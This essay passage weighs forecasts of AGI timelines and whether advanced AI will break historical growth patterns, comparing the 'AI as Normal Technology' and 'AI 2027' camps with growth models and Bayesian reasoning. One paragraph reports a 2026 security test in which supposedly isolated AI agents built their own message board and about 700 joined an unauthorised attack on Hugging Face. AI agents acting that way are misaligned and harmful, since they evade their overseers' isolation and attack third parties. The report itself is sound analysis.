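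In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters again. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

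These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and it doesn't pass half until the late 2050s. However, the definition is so strict that it excludes AI that could do most paid mental work but was still worse than a good professional in a few occupations.

The panel's experts also gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 35 percent chance that it would matter more, and a 30 percent chance that it would matter less. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

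Their forecasts for the near future already look too cautious. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete at least 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. This stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

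The median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR had earlier estimated that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would rise from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in under ten months, or by about March 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would require a doubling time of roughly three years, so the median expert forecast implied a sharp slowdown.

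Forecasters who expect AGI much sooner have also changed their forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. The next AI questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

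## How much should the record count against claims that advanced AI will break the pattern?

People who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and people who expect it to take far longer mostly agree on the history but disagree about whether AI will follow it. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that it will. *AI 2027*, published the same month, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon outdoes people at almost everything.

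### Three speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, innovation and diffusion happen at different speeds. In Narayanan's example, researchers invent the large language model, companies build it into a product such as a code editor, and the product spreads. A few people use it early for small jobs, such as making simple apps, but habits and organisations adapt much later. Diffusion is the slowest stage, so it determines how fast a technology affects the economy. Faster invention does little to speed this up, just as a better motor would not have helped a factory owner in 1900 who still had the old building.

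Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate this as a claim about cause and effect. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by improving itself. They call this a very weak claim, and it is hard to disagree with. But it doesn't by itself imply that the effects will take decades. That conclusion also requires people to be slow to put AI to use.

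If AI has to learn from experience in the real world, slow use would also slow down invention. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, explains that each round of AI progress would then have to wait until people had widely deployed the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more places, which produced data for better software. But safety limited how far each round could go, and the process took more than two decades.

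There is also some evidence from forecasting. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. Wise had earlier found that forecasts from before 1940 were also more accurate about technology than about its social effects.

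### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes their main evidence for slow adoption, a review of about 50 systems that predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. Caution was one reason, since a hospital tool for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

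The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from the most careful adopters, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The group cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

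This is a good reply on how fast people start using AI, but a weaker one on how fast the effects follow. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still sees roughly the same number of patients. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow," which fits this example well.

The group's better argument is that the adopters who matter most in its scenario are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies have few regulators to satisfy, know how to use the technology and can start using a new model on the day they finish it. If AI speeds up AI research, the models could improve enormously while most hospitals are still deciding whether to use them. Factory owners in 1900 had no equivalent, because electric motors did not help people invent better motors.

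The AI Futures Project also doubts that AI must learn slowly from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades self-driving cars needed can't be a general limit on learning to drive. The group expects AI to need less data as it improves. That is plausible, though teenagers start with many years of experience moving around the world.

### What the two sides agree on

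Later in 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They defined this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such AI within ten years, the results would not be normal at all.

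This leaves a much narrower dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need long contact with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* holds that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. Advanced AI could do most paid mental work and AI research but might still be worse than people at some jobs, so it falls between the cases on which the two sides agree. *AI 2027* suggests that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

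Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improving AI is somewhat inconsistent. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself. But a footnote to the joint statement quotes them as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI can improve itself. The position in the footnote seems better, since a laboratory that uses AI to build better AI is deploying it without waiting for anyone else.

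Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast now looks too cautious. In mathematics, at least, AI systems were helping to settle famous open problems at a record rate by the end of 2026.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thought that AI's dangers were abnormal, because even its developers cannot tell in advance what it will be able to do. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) pointed out that they had never used slow diffusion to argue that misuse was a minor risk. An attacker does not need an organisation to adopt anything. The argument they do make about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

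The latest dispute is over whether AI can do AI research at all. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a "shadow evaluation", in which an AI agent works on the main question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its results. The researchers tried this with two papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026 and stated their conclusion in the title of their essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the graders knew an AI had done the work, and that the team was already known for doubting rapid self-improvement. The result may also be out of date, since newer models have come out.

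### Five tests for a break

Some researchers have tried to say in advance what would settle the matter. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests. A break becomes more likely if

- simple trends stop predicting how well AI performs,
- AI systems materially improve themselves without human oversight,
- harm grows faster than audits and other safeguards can contain it,
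- computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress,
- AI overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months, instead of letting them adapt over years.

The tests of self-improvement and of resource limits could give some warning of a break because they concern its possible causes. The test of labour markets, schools and the law would detect a break only once it was under way. The test of trends is the weakest because exponential growth is also continuous, as the AI Futures Project says of its own scenario. A doubling every few months could follow a straight line on a logarithmic graph and still transform the economy, just as transistor counts did while following Moore's forecast.

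Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true singularities, because societies eventually absorbed every earlier shock into new institutions. His examples include writing, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and the Columbian Exchange, which followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas. But the diseases that Europeans brought killed most of the native population of the Americas, and the institutions that survived were mainly across the Atlantic. His claim therefore doesn't rule out breaks that people would very much want to know about beforehand.

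### Two thresholds

A break may also depend on which abilities AI gains. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which people and AI agents form competing firms. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is how well agents work together. Competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals make it less productive. In their numerical example,

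best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

Most people in the example have a coordination score of 0.75, and at that score the best firm has six members. The best size rises to about 16 at a score of 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, a larger firm is always more productive per worker, so a single AI firm takes over in a big enough market.

The model therefore has a competence threshold, where AI becomes better than every person at every task, and a coordination threshold, where its coordination passes 1. Crossing only the competence threshold lowers wages a great deal, but AI firms stay small and people find other work. Crossing the coordination threshold lets one firm supply all of a large market, even if AI is no better than the best people at individual tasks.

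Imas and colleagues think this helps explain why AI has improved so much without transforming the economy. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because information got lost between agents. But they also describe a security test in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated quite well on something other than their assigned task. The agents set up their own message board, and about 700 of them then joined in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

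The model also shows how steady progress can cause a sudden loss of jobs. In one version, AI and people work in the same firm, which gradually replaces people as AI becomes more competent. In another, they work in separate firms. All 12 specialists keep their jobs while AI coordination rises from 0.80 to about 0.85, so employment figures would look normal during that time. AI firms then become cheaper, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

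"At once" here refers to a level of ability, not a date. The model compares economies that have already adjusted, so it leaves out the time needed to found firms, win customers and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument is about how long those steps take. Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts.

### Reasons to leave the reference class

Electricity, computing and the internet might be a poor guide to advanced AI for three reasons. Advanced AI could do research, including research on AI itself, it could replace human labour in general, and anyone with enough computers could copy it.

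Research matters most, because it could make progress feed on itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains when this would happen. If doubling the research effort more than doubles what AI can contribute to research, each round of progress more than pays for the next and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles it, progress slows down. In a simple version of this idea,

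time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

where r is the number of doublings gained from each doubling of total research. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If r is 1.2, the tenth takes about four months. If r is 0.8, it takes nearly five years. A modest change in a number that nobody knows well separates an explosion from a slowdown.

For automated AI research to produce explosive growth, AI has to become more capable, so that it can take over more of the research, and cheaper to run, so that laboratories can afford more automated researchers. If either kind of progress runs into diminishing returns, it will eventually hold back the other. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the main growth models and describes the conditions for such growth as demanding.

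Experiments are the best objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 90 percent of research work 100 times faster but the other 10 percent, mostly waiting for experiments to run, stays the same. The overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2

and it could never exceed 10, however clever the AI. Economists call such slow steps weak links. In the model by Jones and Tonetti that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, they hold back growth even when AI can automate both production and research. Ideas have also become harder to find in many fields. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts this but thinks that automated researchers could more than make up for it. The objection is a strong one against infinite progress. It is weaker against a large break, because research that goes nine times as fast would fit almost a century of progress into ten years.

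If AI had the second property, replacing labour in general, workers could no longer move to work that machines do badly, as office clerks and coal miners could in the past. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many disagreements among economists stem from different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people. The report says it is uncertain whether AI will create new tasks for people on a large scale.

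The best objection to the claim that AI will break the pattern is that the economy also depends on physical work. Suppose AI makes all office work free, but physical work accounts for 40 percent of the cost of everything and each unit of output still needs as much of it as before. Output could then grow to at most 1/0.4, or 2.5 times its old level. If this took 20 years, the economy would grow by an extra 4.7 percent a year, and if it took five, by an extra 20 percent. Physical work limits how large the change can be, but whether it looks like a break depends on how quickly AI is adopted. The limit would rise if AI helped to build good robots.

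Software and songs were already easy to copy, but with advanced AI a company could copy a skilled worker. Training a doctor takes many years, while running another copy of an AI system takes only more computing power. The number of copies is limited by the supply of chips and electricity, and new factories and power stations take years to build. AI companies can raise that limit by making their models more efficient, so that the same chips run more copies.

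Institutions are an objection to all three properties. Laws require that a licensed person sign each prescription, and voters could decide to keep that requirement. Keeping it would slow AI much more in medicine than inside an AI company.

### Growth has changed speed before

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different reference class in a 2000 paper. He treated the history of world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. By his estimates, output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 900 years once they farmed. In the industrial era, it has come to double about every 15 years. The shift to farming made growth roughly 250 times as fast, and the shift to industry sped it up by another factor of roughly 60. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought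 machines able to do human work would be the most likely cause of such a change.

Extending this pattern is a continuity forecast, even though it predicts the most extreme future of all. But the pattern rests on only two changes, and Hanson picked them because growth had sped up. Nobody measured output in prehistory, so the early figures are largely guesses about population size. The industrial change was also slow for those living through it. Crafts found that steam added almost nothing to British growth until the 1830s.

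The base rate for a change of mode also differs by a factor of 50 depending on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. Two changes in about 12,000 years is one every 600 decades, or a 0.17 percent chance per decade. But Hanson found that output grew a few hundredfold in each mode, which is about eight doublings. If a change comes every eight doublings and output doubles every 15 years, the chance is about 8 percent per decade.

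### Weighing the record

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the record with the arguments about AI's special properties:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the reference class. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Take the claim that some large economy will double its output in four years, within ten years of advanced AI arriving. The evidence is that this technology can do research, replace labour in general and be copied. All the numbers that follow are only illustrations. To turn a few past cases into a probability, one can use Laplace's rule of succession:

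probability = (past breaks + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

None of electricity, computing and the internet doubled a large economy in four years, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/5 that the next such technology will, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a technology that will cause such a doubling is three times as likely to have AI's properties as one that won't. The odds for AI are then 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent.

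The table repeats this for other reference classes and ratios. The broad class assumes 50 major technologies with no such break. The last class contains only farming and industry, which both count as breaks because they changed the speed of growth.

| Reference class | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 major technologies, no breaks | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| Electricity, computing and the internet, no breaks | 20% | 43% | 71% |
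| Farming and industry, two breaks | 75% | 90% | 97% |

The answer depends mostly on the choice of reference class, because the prior odds differ by a factor of about 150 between the top and bottom rows, while the ratio differs by only a factor of 10. The bottom row is also the least trustworthy, since farming and industry are in it only because they changed growth. Anyone who puts AI in that row because it replaces labour would double-count that property by including it in the ratio too.

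The 20 percent in the middle row also warrants caution, because most of it comes from Laplace's rule rather than from history. The rule starts at 50 percent when there are no cases, and three cases can't move it very far.

Even three cases is generous, because the later technologies depended on the earlier ones and the evidence on all three comes largely from the same few countries. In each case, people also had to redesign work at the speed at which people do such things. If that was the reason for the delays, the three cases are closer to one observation repeated three times. Statisticians often adjust for this with

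effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between cases. If ρ is 0.5, three cases are worth only 1.5, and Laplace's rule gives 29 percent instead of 20. If they are worth one, it gives 33 percent. AI that did its own redesigning would remove the shared cause of delay, and all three precedents would lose their force together.

Electricity, computing and the internet all lacked the full set of properties, so the likelihood ratio has to come from growth models, which give conflicting results, rather than from the record. For the same reason, the record counts heavily against some arguments for a break and hardly at all against others. If any general-purpose technology had a 70 percent chance of causing explosive growth, the chance of seeing none in three independent cases would be 0.3³, or under 3 percent, so the record is strong evidence against that view.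 But someone who thinks that only a technology able to do research would cause explosive growth would not have expected it from electricity, so the record barely affects the case for that view.

Herbert Simon and "The Triple Revolution" made similar claims in the past. They were mainly wrong about what machines would soon be able to do, so their failures did not show how such machines would have affected the economy. Those failures are a good reason to doubt confident dates for advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would have large effects once it existed.

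### Which claims the record supports

The record best supports the claim that AI's effects will arrive at the same pace as those of earlier technologies in settings where organisations have to change, as factories and shops did. The history of electric motors counts against a forecast that AI will transform most hospitals within three years. The record is a much weaker guide to AI's effects inside AI companies and to its use by attackers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined.

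When a claim about AI concerns the same trends as the record, how much the record counts against it depends on what is being measured. The largest surge in the record was growth of 5 percent a year in American factories in the 1920s, so a forecast of 20 percent for a whole economy goes far beyond anything these technologies did. But steep trends in cost and performance often lasted for decades, and extending the current ones for AI leads quickly to systems that can do very long tasks. Someone who trusts the record can't easily accept steady growth in output and reject steady growth in AI's abilities, although the two can't both continue indefinitely without affecting each other.

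Same-use claims have the worst track record. Electricity, computers and the internet all began by doing old jobs and later did new ones, which counts against forecasts that AI will remain a faster way to do existing work, such as writing reports. The record on same-problem claims is mixed, and AI could again weaken remedies that rely on harm being expensive or difficult to do.

### Preparing for something unlikely

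People can reasonably prepare for a break that they don't expect. Preparing is worth its cost if

probability > cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss avoided)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would avoid half of a $100 billion loss. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2 percent, and nearly every entry in the table above exceeds 2 percent. If the same measure cost $30 billion, it would be worth taking only if the chance were above 60 percent.

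The AI Futures Project uses the start of the Covid pandemic as an example. On March 3, 2020, Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extended the rising curve of cases, with "base-raters", who thought the world seldom changes quickly. The base-raters had a respectable method, but masks and tests would have been worth buying even for someone who thought the base-raters were probably right. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but replies that people should still weigh the risks instead of treating uncertainty as safety.

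Narayanan and Kapoor object that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no useful reference class and no precise model. The table supports their view that any single figure would be unreliable. But deciding whether to act requires only a rough idea of whether the probability is above or below the threshold for acting, and for cheap measures that threshold is very low.

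The record gives more reason for caution about costly measures, because it includes expensive preparations for growth that did not come, such as the fibre networks of the 1990s. Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on releasing AI models with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy. They expect the restrictions to work less well, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society that would help against many kinds of attack.

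In July 2026, economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation in a statement warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The Decoder points out that the statement says only that this "could" happen and names no dates or policies. Without policies, there are no costs to weigh against the risk, so the signatories can agree that preparation is urgent while disagreeing about almost everything it would involve.
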